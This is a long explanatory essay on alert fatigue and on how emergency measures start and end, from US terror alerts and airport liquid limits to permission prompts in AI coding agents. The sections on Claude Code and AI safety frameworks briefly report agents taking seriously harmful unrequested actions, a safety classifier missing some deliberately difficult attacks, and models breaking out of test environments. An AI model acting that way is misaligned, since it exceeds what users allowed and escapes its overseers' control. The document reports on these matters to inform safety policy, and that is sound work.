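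Negotiation would also reveal conflicting plans. In one exercise, officials discovered that a city planned to evacuate its people into a neighbouring state after a radiological attack. The city had not told that state, which planned to close its highways during a red alert.

The proposal's weakness is that the government had already tried something similar. The threat scale's designers had expected agencies and local officials to spend a year working out what they would do at each level, but the officials had more urgent work and never finished. Shapiro and Cohen suggest tying federal grants to participation and starting with the 46 most threatened urban areas. This would give cities a reason to take part, though they might produce only enough paperwork to get the money.

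Their diagnosis explains why local officials ignored the alerts better than it explains why federal agencies did less over time. Agencies had to follow the system whether or not they trusted it, and GAO's evidence suggests that much of the fall in their costs came from better everyday security.

### The case for the colours

The system's defenders said critics were wrong to judge it by its usefulness to the public. In February 2004 the Deputy Secretary of Homeland Security told Congress that the threat information accompanying a change in level was mainly for security professionals. A police commander or a power station's security manager could receive a confidential advisory alongside the public colour, and could prepare measures for orange in advance even if the colour meant nothing to commuters.

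Shapiro and Cohen, who thought the system had failed, still credited it with giving federal, state and local planners a common language. The planners' written plans became more consistent and more careful about public warnings. The department also found that it could work without the public scale. When it lowered the national level in January 2004, it privately encouraged certain cities and industries, including nuclear plants and transit systems, to keep up their extra security.

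But professionals also complained to GAO. Eighteen of 25 federal agencies said that a lack of threat information had made the alerts harder to handle. Although the colours gave officials a shared vocabulary, participants in two large national exercises, in 2003 and 2005, were unsure what different agencies should do at red.

In July 2009, Janet Napolitano, who had become Secretary of Homeland Security that year, ordered a 60-day review of the system. According to Security Debrief, the task force found indifference to the system at best and "a disturbing lack of public confidence" at worst. Its members agreed that the system needed reform but disagreed about whether to keep the colours.

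### Specific alerts, and then silence

In April 2011 the department replaced the colours with the National Terrorism Advisory System, which had two kinds of alert. An "elevated" alert would warn of a credible threat without a specific time or place, and an "imminent" alert would warn of a credible, specific and impending one. Each would describe the threat, the area affected and the steps people could take.

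Each alert would also end after two weeks unless the intelligence justified an extension, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Homeland Security scrapping color-coded alert system*. Napolitano wanted to avoid alerts "that never seem to disappear". As designed, the new system dealt with most of GAO's complaints about content and made a permanent orange much less likely.

The department then issued no alerts for more than four years. It issued none after American forces killed Osama bin Laden in May 2011, or in 2014, when White House officials warned through other channels that the Islamic State might attack the United States. By May 2015 the system's Facebook page had more than 32,000 followers but no posts.

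Grossman interviewed two former department officials who disagreed about why nobody had used the system. David Heyman, who helped to design it, said that other channels worked so well that the government would rarely need a formal alert. The FBI and the department were already sending joint intelligence bulletins to police and other officials. Caryn Wagner, who had led the department's intelligence office, thought the system was an improvement but said that one reason nobody had used it was that its designers "really didn't understand how intelligence worked".

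Both explanations fit how the threshold works. If the authorities know enough about a plot to describe it in public, they can often arrest the plotters, and they foiled more than 20 terrorism-related plots in the system's first year. If they know much less, the information does not qualify for an alert. Alerts are therefore limited to the few cases in which officials know enough to warn the public but too little to stop the attack themselves. The old system's loose threshold led to vague alerts, while so few threats met the new system's stricter test that it produced no alerts.

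In December 2015 the department added a third type of notice, the *bulletin*, for general trends and developments that do not meet the threshold for an alert (ASDWA, *DHS Modifies Threat Alert System*, 2015). The bulletin brought back the general warning that the department had tried to abandon in 2011, but without a colour and separate from the alerts.

The department issued a bulletin in June 2025, the day after American aircraft bombed nuclear sites in Iran. Officials warned of a heightened threat, including likely low-level cyberattacks by hackers who supported Iran, and set the bulletin to expire after three months. It was more informative than a change from yellow to orange because it gave the reason for the warning and an end date. But the department still could not use it to make a city or a company pay for extra guards, and each recipient had to decide what, if anything, to do.

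## Why do people ignore alerts, and what helps?

A police chief who did nothing during an American orange alert may have had one of three reasons, any of which would look like indifference to an outsider. She may not have known about the alert, since state and local officials sometimes heard about alerts from the news before the federal government told them. She may have known about it and doubted it. Or she may have believed it but had no money for overtime, or not known which building to guard.

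The same failures can occur on a hospital ward. A nurse may not hear a patient's monitor over the others. He may hear it but assume that a sensor has come loose again. Or he may believe the alarm but think that a colleague will answer it. A louder alarm would help in the first case, a more accurate monitor in the second, and a rule about who answers each alarm in the third.

*Effectiveness of wireless emergency alerts for social distancing against COVID-19 in Korea* draws on earlier research into disaster warnings to divide people's response into two phases. People first receive, understand and believe the warning. They then work out whether the danger applies to them and decide what to do. A warning can fail at any of these steps.

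The French periodical Risques Infos counted 64 countries that could send emergency alerts to mobile phones by February 2026, up from two in 2011, and asked why some people switch the alerts off. Anyone who does so because the last few alerts seemed pointless will miss the next one, even if it is accurate.

### False alarms in the laboratory

The *cry-wolf effect* is a loss of trust in alerts because of earlier false alarms. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) cites the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz for the worry that people who hear too many false warnings become complacent and stop protecting themselves. The effect is one cause of *alert fatigue*, the decline in response among people who have received many alerts that came to nothing. People can also tire of responding to alerts they still believe.

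In laboratory tests, most people respond to an alarm about as often as it is right. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) found this pattern, called *probability matching*, in about 90% of subjects. If an alarm is right a quarter of the time, these people respond to it about a quarter of the time. The other 10% responded to all of the alarms or none.

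Probability matching works badly because someone who answers a quarter of the alarms, without being able to tell which are real, will miss about three quarters of the real emergencies. Under the cost-loss rule, if one alarm is worth answering, so is every alarm like it. At the invented port, where about one alert in 556 comes before an attack, guards who matched their responses to that rate would almost certainly do nothing on the day of the attack.

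People who still trust alerts may miss them because they run out of time. Analysts in a security operations centre, the office that watches an organisation's computer networks for intruders, check alerts one by one. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) compared a group reviewing alerts with a 50% false alarm rate to a group with an 86% rate. An analyst checks two alerts for every real attack at the lower rate and about seven at the higher one. The experiment measured how many attacks people detected, how often they were right when they called an alert real, and how long they took. Measuring time separately is useful because a careful analyst may keep finding attacks by working more slowly, until there are more alerts than she can read in a shift and some go unread.

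LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, tested the higher warning threshold that Roulston and Smith modelled. Students managed a road maintenance company over 60 simulated nights, and the roads froze on 18 of them. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and failing to salt them before a freeze cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%. Most of the students received computer advice on whether to salt, and LeClerc varied the chance of freezing at which the computer recommended it.

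| Chance of freezing at which the computer advised salt | Nights it advised salt | False alarms | Share of advice that was false | Freezes it missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 68% | 0 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 64% | 2 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 6 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 53% | 11 |

Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% did not significantly change the quality of students' decisions, their trust or their willingness to follow the advice. At 40%, they trusted the forecasts slightly more than at 20% but followed the advice less, possibly because they noticed the missed freezes. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* (2007) separates two kinds of dependence on an alarm: false alarms make people less likely to act when it sounds, while missed events make them less likely to relax when it is silent. A student who had seen several unannounced freezes might well have salted the roads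 on nights when the computer advised against it.

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), the published version of the experiment, compared the 10% and 20% thresholds. The students who received nine more false alarms followed the advice less often and trusted it less, according to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. LeClerc and Joslyn called this a significant cry-wolf effect of moderate size. Their results suggest that an organisation should avoid alerts below the sensible threshold, but they give it little reason to raise the threshold further in the hope of winning trust.

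### Tornadoes and air raids

False warnings have also been linked to higher casualties in tornadoes, where people risk their lives rather than the few dollars that students risk in a computer laboratory. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, by the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, estimated that a tornado would kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more where the share of false warnings was one standard deviation higher. The paper also found that false alarms and warning time had effects of about the same size, which suggests that the National Weather Service could not save lives simply by accepting more false alarms in return for longer warning times, or the reverse.

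These are large effects, but casualty records do not show whether the victims ignored a warning. Trainor and colleagues telephoned 804 residents within a month of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010, asked what they had done, and compared the answers with each county's false-alarm record. In their statistical model, when a county's false-alarm share was ten percentage points higher, residents' odds of taking any protective action were about 18% lower, and their odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower.

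Whether distrust explains the result is less clear. Nearly two thirds of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although in most of the counties more than half of alerts were false alarms. People's beliefs about false alarms did not predict whether they acted. Past false alarms may have affected them without their keeping count, or the counties may have differed in some way the survey did not measure. Only about one household in nine responded, which makes the estimates less reliable.

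A larger study, Lim, Liu and Egnoto's *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), found no such effect in four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. On average, about 87% of the tornado warnings in respondents' counties had been false alarms, but respondents estimated 39%. Neither the actual share of false alarms nor the number of warnings predicted whether people said they had taken protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had acted.

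People who had ignored a warning could give several reasons. The most common, chosen by 1,341 respondents, was that they did not think the storm was a threat. Previous experience led 868 to think they were not in danger, and only 459 said they had not believed the alert was accurate. People can therefore accept that a tornado is coming and still assume it will hit somebody else, much as people in American towns could assume during a nationwide orange alert that any attack would happen elsewhere.

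False alarms also bothered people less than forecasters fear. About 58% of respondents said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 44% said it would make them more critical of those warnings. Their main feelings after a false alarm were relief and gratitude. These answers are weaker evidence than records of behaviour, because people do not always do what they say they will. Together, the tornado studies make a cry-wolf effect plausible but leave its size uncertain.

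Ukraine provides better evidence about behaviour, because mobile phones recorded people's movements. *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak, 2023) tracked 17 million devices through more than 3,000 air-raid alerts from March to September 2022. At first, people moved quickly after an alert, but by late summer they moved much less.

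The researchers checked whether people had simply found better ways to shelter. Phones record altitude, and in the early months the readings dropped after an alert as people went underground. Later the readings did not drop, so people had not replaced running with sheltering in basements. Many Ukrainians also followed a "rule of two walls", staying indoors with at least two walls between themselves and the street. But the response fell just as much among people who were well away from home or on the move, who probably could not use that method.

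False alarms did not explain the decline either, since people responded less over time even when the alerts were more informative. The response faded fastest in places that had recently spent the most time under alert. Van Dijcke and colleagues conclude that people had alert fatigue. They estimate that the public's response prevented 35% to 45% of potential civilian casualties, and that a further 8% to 15% of casualties in the later months could have been avoided if people had kept responding as they did at first.

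If people are tired rather than distrustful, more accurate alerts may not be enough. Officials may also need to make alerts shorter, or cover a smaller area with each one, so that fewer people spend hours in a shelter. People responded nearly twice as strongly on days when the Ukrainian government also sent special nationwide warnings about Russian operations. But people probably had other reasons to be afraid on those days, so the warnings may explain only part of the difference. If a government sent such warnings every day, people would presumably grow tired again.

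### Approving an AI agent's actions

Claude Code is Anthropic's AI coding agent, which writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. By default, it originally asked for the user's approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

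Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone does not prove that nobody reads them, because we can't tell good reviewers from bad ones by their approval rate without knowing how many of the commands were dangerous. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer, who refused every dangerous command and nothing else, would approve 99.9% of prompts. A careless reviewer who refused 3% of prompts at random would approve 97% and catch only 3% of the dangerous commands.

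The 97% figure means that a prompt rarely changes what happens, so most of the interruptions bring no direct benefit. Anthropic also reported that users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they don't approve everything they are asked about. The two rates are not directly comparable, because a user might reject a plan for being clumsy or missing the point, while a single command offers much less to disagree with.

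Researchers can only measure attention directly by planting a dangerous command and seeing who stops it. Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no damage. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused.

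Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline fits alert fatigue, though testers who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve them from the start. Fatigue cannot be the whole explanation, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. Permission prompts appear before both safe and dangerous commands, so seeing one gives the user no reason to expect danger. Most likely, people did not notice what they were approving.

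Anthropic's *auto mode* replaces most prompts with a classifier, a separate automated check that blocks commands it flags as risky. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so the other 110 would have got past both. Adding the testers' review would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers were not working on their own projects. A programmer whose own files were at stake might read more carefully, so the true gap may be smaller. Anthropic also designed the test and was using the results to justify a change to its own product. In a separate exercise with Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, the classifier at first missed 12% of a set of deliberately difficult attacks, then 7% after improvements.

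Anthropic's data from real use shows a similar pattern. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. These figures are harder to interpret because an AI model graded the harm and users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect who used each mode and for what work.

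Frequent prompts had led many users to remove the protection altogether, so careful human review often wasn't happening. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced an extension to most of its Claude apps. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice makes more sense when reviews are rare, because someone who sees two prompts a day has time to read both.

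### Choosing a remedy

The available remedies address different failures, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

| Remedy | Failure it mainly addresses | Evidence | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer alerts | People do not notice or believe them | Mixed | More missed events, if the threshold rises |
| Stated probability | People do not believe the alert | Experimental | Officials may not know the probability |
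| Named action and owner | Nobody acts | Indirect | The plan may not suit the event |
| Explanation after a false alarm | People stop believing alerts | Mostly expert advice | It may reveal secrets |
| Drills | Nobody acts | Indirect | Disruption; confusion with real alerts |
| Automatic default | Any of the three | Anthropic's own tests, for AI agents | False alarms take effect without a decision |

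Better instruments or intelligence can reduce false alarms without missing more real events, but raising the threshold for an alert usually means missing more of them. The National Weather Service has put more emphasis on reducing false tornado alarms. Lim and colleagues report that since 2012 a smaller share of its warnings have been false alarms, but it has also detected a smaller share of tornadoes and given less notice. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* asked whether the change might still save lives, and Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit. His own research found that false alarms and warning time matter about equally, so whether the change saves lives depends on how much notice people lose.

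Stating a probability has the best experimental support. Some of LeClerc's students saw the chance of freezing alongside the computer's advice. When the computer used the 20% threshold, their decisions had an average expected cost of $991 a night, compared with $1,050 for students who saw only the advice. They also followed the advice more often. Following it every time would have cost $920, so showing the probability closed a little under half of the gap.

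Including a probability in an alert probably helps because it makes a false alarm seem less like a broken promise. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of ice and the road stays dry, the forecast was not necessarily wrong. But the students saw probabilities between 8% and 51%, whereas an alert at the invented port means a 0.18% chance of attack. Guards may find an alert with that number less persuasive than one with no number. It might be better to tell them that the danger is 18 times higher than usual but still very small, and that the response is cheap enough to be worthwhile. Alerts should include a precise figure only if the intelligence supports one.

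The case for a named action rests partly on research into household emergency plans. Among the people Trainor and colleagues surveyed, those without a plan had less than half the odds of taking protective action than those with one had. The plan may not explain the whole difference, because cautious families are more likely both to write one and to take shelter. Still, a family that has already chosen a room has one less decision to make when the siren sounds.

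Naming an owner for each alert also addresses the delay that occurs when people wait for others to act. In the survey by Lim and colleagues, 443 people said they had not acted because nobody else was acting. The same can happen when a message goes to a whole security team and everyone waits for a colleague. A nuclear plant avoids this by giving the decision to its shift manager. The owner also needs authority to carry out the response. An analyst who is allowed to report an intrusion but not to disconnect a computer can read every alert promptly and still fail to stop the intruder.

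Organisations often fail to explain false alarms, although doing so takes little effort. Trainor and colleagues note that the Weather Service had no formal way to tell the public that a warning had been false, or why. When they asked people to define a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that did not happen, such as a funnel cloud that never touched the ground. Another 35% described a warning without just cause, and a few of them spoke of lies. A short explanation might move people from the less trusting group to the more trusting one, although the survey did not test this. Deterrence and secrecy, however, limit what security officials can explain.

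Drills let staff practise the action they are supposed to take, but they can add to the problem if people confuse them with real alerts. About 7% of people in the same survey defined a false alarm as a test or malfunction of the warning system. Organisations should therefore label both drills and real alerts clearly. A useful drill also checks every step, including whether the message reaches the person on duty at night and whether that person can carry out the measure without waiting for a manager.

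The remaining remedy is to decide in advance what happens if nobody answers. A permission prompt already has a safe default, because the agent waits until the user responds, although one careless click overrides it. Many security alerts have an unsafe default, because the intruder carries on if nobody reads the message. An organisation could instead set its system to cut off a suspicious computer after ten minutes unless the person on duty cancels the order. The measure would then work even if that person was asleep, unsure or waiting for somebody else to act.

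Automatic measures suit cases in which a mistake does little harm and is easy to reverse. Red lights on a Swiss road can stop traffic for a few minutes without much harm, but shutting down a hospital's network by mistake could hurt patients. False alarms also do more damage, since each one now takes effect unless somebody intervenes. If they are frequent, staff will get used to clicking "cancel" out of habit, just as users do with approving permission prompts. To partly guard against repeated errors by its classifier, Claude Code's auto mode goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. An organisation could use a similar rule for security alerts, so that after several cancellations in a row the next alert goes to a second person instead of the first.

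## How do emergency measures end, and why do some become permanent?

Shorter alerts would tire people less, but an official who ends one risks being blamed for the next attack, while most of the burden of continuing it falls on other people. In 2007, Frankfurt airport was confiscating 2,500 litres of duty-free liquids a day from transfer passengers arriving from outside the European Union, according to a director of the Irish airport retailer Aer Rianta quoted in The Irish Times' *Aircraft security regulations to be maintained in spite of doubts*. The national experts who kept the liquids rule in force did not pay for those bottles. Ireland had voted against the rule because Aer Rianta relied on duty-free sales.

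A quiet period is also hard to interpret, because it can mean that the threat has passed or that the measures are working. Suppose, as an invented example, that officials think there is a 50% chance that a group of plotters is still active, and that an active group would have a 20% chance of attacking in any month without extra security. Six quiet months without extra security would lower their estimate that the group is active to about 21%. But if extra security cuts the monthly chance of an attack to 2% by deterring the group, six quiet months would lower the estimate only to 47%. The better a measure deters attackers, the less officials learn from a quiet month, so they may never feel sure enough to end it.

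### Liquids in the cabin

In August 2006, British police broke up a plot to destroy airliners with liquid explosives hidden in drink bottles. British airports banned almost all hand luggage, and American airports banned nearly all liquids from the cabin. Airlines could not operate normally for long under such bans. By November, passengers on both sides of the Atlantic could carry small amounts of liquid again, in containers of up to 100 ml.

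The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 1546/2006* (2006) added this limit to the European Union's common airport standards less than two months after the police uncovered the plot. Its preamble called for a review every six months, but the published text had no end date, and the detailed rules were in a secret annex. At the first review, a committee of experts from the member states met in secret and kept the limit. It did not have to publish its reasons.

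Critics questioned whether the limit worked. At a hearing in the European Parliament, a physicist said that airport X-ray machines could not distinguish explosives from aftershave, and a security specialist said that bombers could use solids or bottles smaller than 100 ml. In September 2007, the Parliament passed a resolution that repeated the point about X-ray machines and asked the Commission to repeal the limit unless further conclusive facts supported it. Jacques Barrot, the transport commissioner, rejected the request and said that Europe "must not lower its guard", according to Dawn's *EU spurns proposal on air liquids ban* (2007).

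Greens/EFA's *Air travel security* (2009), a press release from a group in the European Parliament, said that the rule would expire in 2010 and that the Commission meant to extend it to 2014. European and British officials then announced a series of dates for lifting the limit.

| Date announced | Which limit would end | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 29 April 2011 | EU limit on liquids from non-EU airports and airlines | The Commission deleted the date |
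| 29 April 2013 | EU limit on all liquids | The Commission replaced the date with gradual lifting |
| Early 2016, "if possible" | EU limit on all liquids | The limit stayed |
| 1 December 2022 | Limit at major British airports | The government set a new date |
| 1 June 2024 | Limit at major British airports | Some airports got up to another year |

The 2011 date failed because few airports would have had the equipment. Siim Kallas, a later transport commissioner, called April 2013 a "clear and final deadline", Airport Technology reported, but the European Commission abandoned it six weeks beforehand. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 245/2013* (2013) cited the "considerable operational risk" of making every airport screen every liquid.

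The European Commission took a smaller step instead. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 246/2013* (2013) required airports to screen medicines, baby food and duty-free liquids in sealed bags from January 2014. The Commission hoped to lift the remaining restrictions within the following two years.

Britain's dates also depended on equipment. Business Traveller's *All major UK airports to have 3D baggage scanners by 2022* (2019) reported the first deadline, which the government missed during the pandemic. The government announced a second in *Passengers to benefit from biggest shake-up of airport security rules in decades*, and later extended that one too. The government's *Airports granted extensions to install cutting-edge security technology* explained that suppliers were still recovering from the pandemic and that some airports had to build new screening halls for the heavy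 machines. It also said the government was considering fines for airports that missed their new deadlines.

With each of these dates, officials were predicting when manufacturers could supply good enough scanners and airports could install them, not when the terrorist threat would pass. When a prediction was wrong, the same officials could change the date.

Some airports lifted the limit on liquids and then had to bring it back. On 9 June 2024, the British government reimposed it at six regional airports that already had the new scanners. The Department for Transport's *DfT statement on airport liquid restrictions* (2024) called this a temporary move to allow improvements to the equipment and said it was not a response to a specific threat. The European Commission reimposed the limit across the European Union from 1 September, after technical evidence showed that approved scanners needed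 to perform better.

This time, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2108* (2024) allowed the Commission to lift the restriction once laboratories had shown that a revised scanner met the required detection standard. The restriction applied only to scanner models approved before August 2024. According to ACI EUROPE's *Europe’s airports issue stark warning, calling for urgent EU leadership and action* (2025), the Commission lifted it in July 2025 for flights from EU airports with recertified scanners from one manufacturer, Smiths Detection, and allowed containers of up to two litres.

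The 100ml liquid limit is ending one airport at a time, and sometimes one checkpoint at a time. In Germany, the change applied only at checkpoints with the advanced scanners (Connor, 2025, *Europe's airports prepare to ease unpopular liquid rules*). Heathrow finished installing its scanners in January 2026, more than three years after Britain's first deadline (Eastern Eye, *Heathrow becomes world's largest airport to ditch 100ml liquid limit*). Shannon followed in September (Claffey, 2026, *Shannon Airport ends 100ml liquid limit for passenger hand luggage*). The American limit was still in force that month. Officials were considering letting members of PreCheck, a paid programme for passengers who have passed a background check, carry full water bottles (CBS News, *Some TSA PreCheck travelers may be able to bring full water bottles*).

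### Shoes at the checkpoint

The American rule on shoes ended much more abruptly. A passenger tried to set off explosives in his shoes on a flight to the United States in 2001, and from 2006 the government made passengers take off their shoes for screening. PreCheck members became exempt in 2013 (Axios, *TSA's shoe removal rule gets the boot*, 2025). On 8 July 2025, Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, ended the rule at every American airport at once. Michigan Public's *Shoes off at the airport?* (2025) quoted her as crediting new technology and several layers of screening. TSA's announcement, *DHS to End 'Shoes-Off' Travel Policy* (2025), also promised shorter waits.

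The department's inspector general then sent undercover testers through airport checkpoints with simulated weapons and explosives. In a classified report, he questioned whether the change had come before scanners could reliably detect threats in shoes, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*. The department restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them TSA leaders, so the TSA could not properly respond to the problem.

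In April 2026, Senator Tammy Duckworth demanded that TSA restore the shoes-off rule. In a letter, she called ending it a "reckless act" and named Noem, who had left office the month before (WTOP News, *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its ‘shoes-on’ policy*, 2026). Passengers were still keeping their shoes on in September, according to The Indian Express' *US Airport Security*.

Duckworth's letter shows how quickly blame can fall on the person who ends a measure, even when no attack has followed. But Noem's decision was popular, so officials sometimes gain from ending one. Reversing the decision was the greater difficulty. In Europe, permission to carry larger bottles depended on test results, so the Commission could withdraw it after poor results without admitting a mistake. Noem had presented ending the shoe rule as a success, so restoring it would have meant admitting failure. Outsiders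 cannot tell whether the inspector general was right, because his evidence is secret.

### When a measure is worth keeping

Some emergency measures last because they prove useful. After the 2001 attacks, governments required airlines to fit reinforced cockpit doors, and few people now want to remove them. Even a leading European Parliament critic of the liquids limit accepted that the threat was real. Arresting one group of plotters does not stop others from knowing how to make a liquid bomb.

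Attacks are too rare for attack statistics to show whether a measure is worth keeping. Covert tests are more informative. Testers can carry dummy bombs through checkpoints with and without the measure and compare how many the staff find. If staff find no more bombs when passengers remove their shoes, the rule only delays passengers. If they find many more, officials can weigh that gain against the delay. Records of what screeners confiscate also help, though they don't capture attackers who stayed away.

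Exemptions allow another kind of comparison. PreCheck passengers kept their shoes on for 12 years before everyone else could, but they had passed background checks, so their record does not show that the rule was useless. The gradual lifting of the liquids limit offers a fairer comparison, since similar passengers now face different rules at different airports. Researchers could compare covert test results and queue lengths across these airports.

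The reasons officials give for renewing a measure are also evidence of whether it is still needed. If they can describe the attack it stops, what it costs and why a cheaper alternative would not work, they probably have a case. If they renew it in the same words every six months and produce no new data, they are more likely acting out of habit.

On this evidence, officials probably kept the liquids limit for security reasons and not just out of habit. It lasted while airports had no good way to detect liquid explosives, and officials began to lift it when they thought they had one. When the scanners performed worse than expected, officials brought the limit back despite the embarrassment. However, nobody published evidence that 100 ml was the right limit, so the rule may have been stricter or looser than it should have been.

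### Ways to force an ending

A sunset date forces a decision only if the measure ends when nobody acts. It works poorly if the people who issued the measure can easily renew it, as TSA's repeated renewals of its aviation directives showed. A stricter version requires someone else to approve each renewal, as with American grid emergency orders.

Several American states moved towards this arrangement after COVID-19. In Pennsylvania, the governor could renew an emergency declaration every 90 days, and legislators who wanted to end it needed a two-thirds majority to override his veto. In 2021, voters changed the state constitution so that a declaration ends after 21 days unless a majority of the legislature votes to extend it.

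In 2020 Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergency declarations indefinitely. Within days, the state health department reissued some of the same restrictions under a public health law. Limiting one power may therefore not end the measures if officials can reimpose them under another.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites both cases, along with new limits in Kentucky and Ohio. It argues that such reforms became needlessly partisan because they came after governors had used their powers. It suggests that in future emergencies, including those involving AI, a declaration should lapse unless legislators ratify it within a period such as 14 days. Each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. The governor could still act in the first hours. But legislators also fear blame for the next disaster, so they may approve every renewal,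 and a hostile legislature could end a declaration that is still needed.

A step-down test is a written agreement on what evidence would end an emergency measure. Officials set it at the start, before anyone has a decision to defend, so lifting the measure depends less on nerve and politics. The test works better for a measure that responds to a known fault, such as a weak scanner, than for one that responds to a terrorist threat. Nobody can specify in advance which intelligence would prove that a group has given up, so a measure triggered by a threat usually needs an expiry date as well.

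A review after each activation can reveal problems that an end date would not. Reviewers can ask what the measures cost, what they detected and whether they suited the threat. After the Nord Stream sabotage, Norwegian ports might have learned sooner from such a review that their level 2 plans barely covered sabotage. Europe's experience with restrictions on liquids suggests that reviewers should also publish as much of their reasoning as they safely can.

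If a review finds that a measure is worth keeping, officials can move it into the baseline through ordinary rule-making. They usually publish a proposal, estimate its cost and let the people affected object. The European Union skipped most of these steps when it made its liquids limit a standing rule. Members of the Parliament could comment on the text but not amend it, and the member states' votes were never made public. A fuller procedure might have produced the same limit, but it would have brought out the objections about detection and duty-free sales before the rule was made, rather than afterward.

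### Months at a raised level

Some threats last so long that organisations can't realistically step down early. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 raised the risk of cyberattacks on British organisations. That July, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency, advised them to prepare for a long period of raised security.

The NCSC distinguishes an acute phase, when organisations strengthen their defences and fix weaknesses, from a protracted phase, when they maintain the stronger defences. According to Business Wales' *Avoiding staff burnout during extended cyber threat*, the NCSC expected that the threat might fall, but probably not to its old level, so some of the extra measures might become permanent and raise the baseline.

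Security staff were already tired before the invasion. NCSC's *Preparing the long haul* (2022) listed the pandemic, a rise in ransomware and a serious flaw in widely used software called Log4j among the pressures on them. It warned that long periods of intense pressure can lead to burnout, unsafe behaviour and errors.

The agency's advice, summarised in *NCSC issues new guidance on long-term cyber resilience*, includes spreading work evenly and making sure front-line staff can take breaks. Managers should let staff make everyday decisions without extra approval, which also removes a source of delay. They should revisit decisions from the first weeks, when people may have accepted risks or postponed work because they expected the emergency to be short. The NCSC also recommends bringing forward planned improvements to networks. Once a company closes off an exposed system, for example, nobody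 has to watch it every night.

Managers cannot rely on staff to notice their own exhaustion. NCSC's *Managing staff welfare* (2022), a guide to looking after people during a cyber incident, warns that staff who thrive in a crisis may become too invested in it to see signs of their own burnout. It advises managers to make staff feel free to speak up when they are overwhelmed, or when they see worrying signs in a colleague who may not want to tell a manager.

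## Do AI developers already have a baseline and an emergency tier?

Most large AI developers have published the extra safeguards they will apply as their models become more capable. They have published much less about what they would do for a day or a week if criminals misused a model on a large scale, or if a model broke out of its test environment. In the summer of 2026 some models did break out, and OpenAI and Anthropic had to improvise emergency measures.

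### Safeguards that follow capability

Twelve companies published safety frameworks after an AI summit in Seoul in 2024. The frameworks rely on what *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) calls "if-then commitments", under which a company will apply certain safeguards if tests show that a model has a certain dangerous ability. Nobody has to predict when a model will gain that ability, because the test result triggers the safeguards.

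The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. If a model reaches High, OpenAI does not release it until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also control that risk during development, even if it never plans to release the model. A group of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends which safeguards to use.

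Neilon (2024) notes in *From Crisis to Control* that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework both emphasize protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its owner's safeguards. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research report that Google DeepMind has also committed to test for abilities that could help a model "undermine human control".

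*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of every competitor would have scored 54%, so the low scores do not just reflect an impossible standard. However, the scores measure written promises, and a company may do more than it promises. One of the evaluators had also helped to write the standard. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, after the evaluation.

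A model can become more dangerous without changing, for example when criminals find a new way around its safeguards or connect it to better tools. Stelling and colleagues therefore want companies to keep checking after release that their safeguards work. Most frameworks scored near zero on commitments to identify new kinds of risk and had no defined process for detecting emerging threats. They concentrated on known dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Norwegian ports had the same problem in 2022, when their plans barely considered sabotage.

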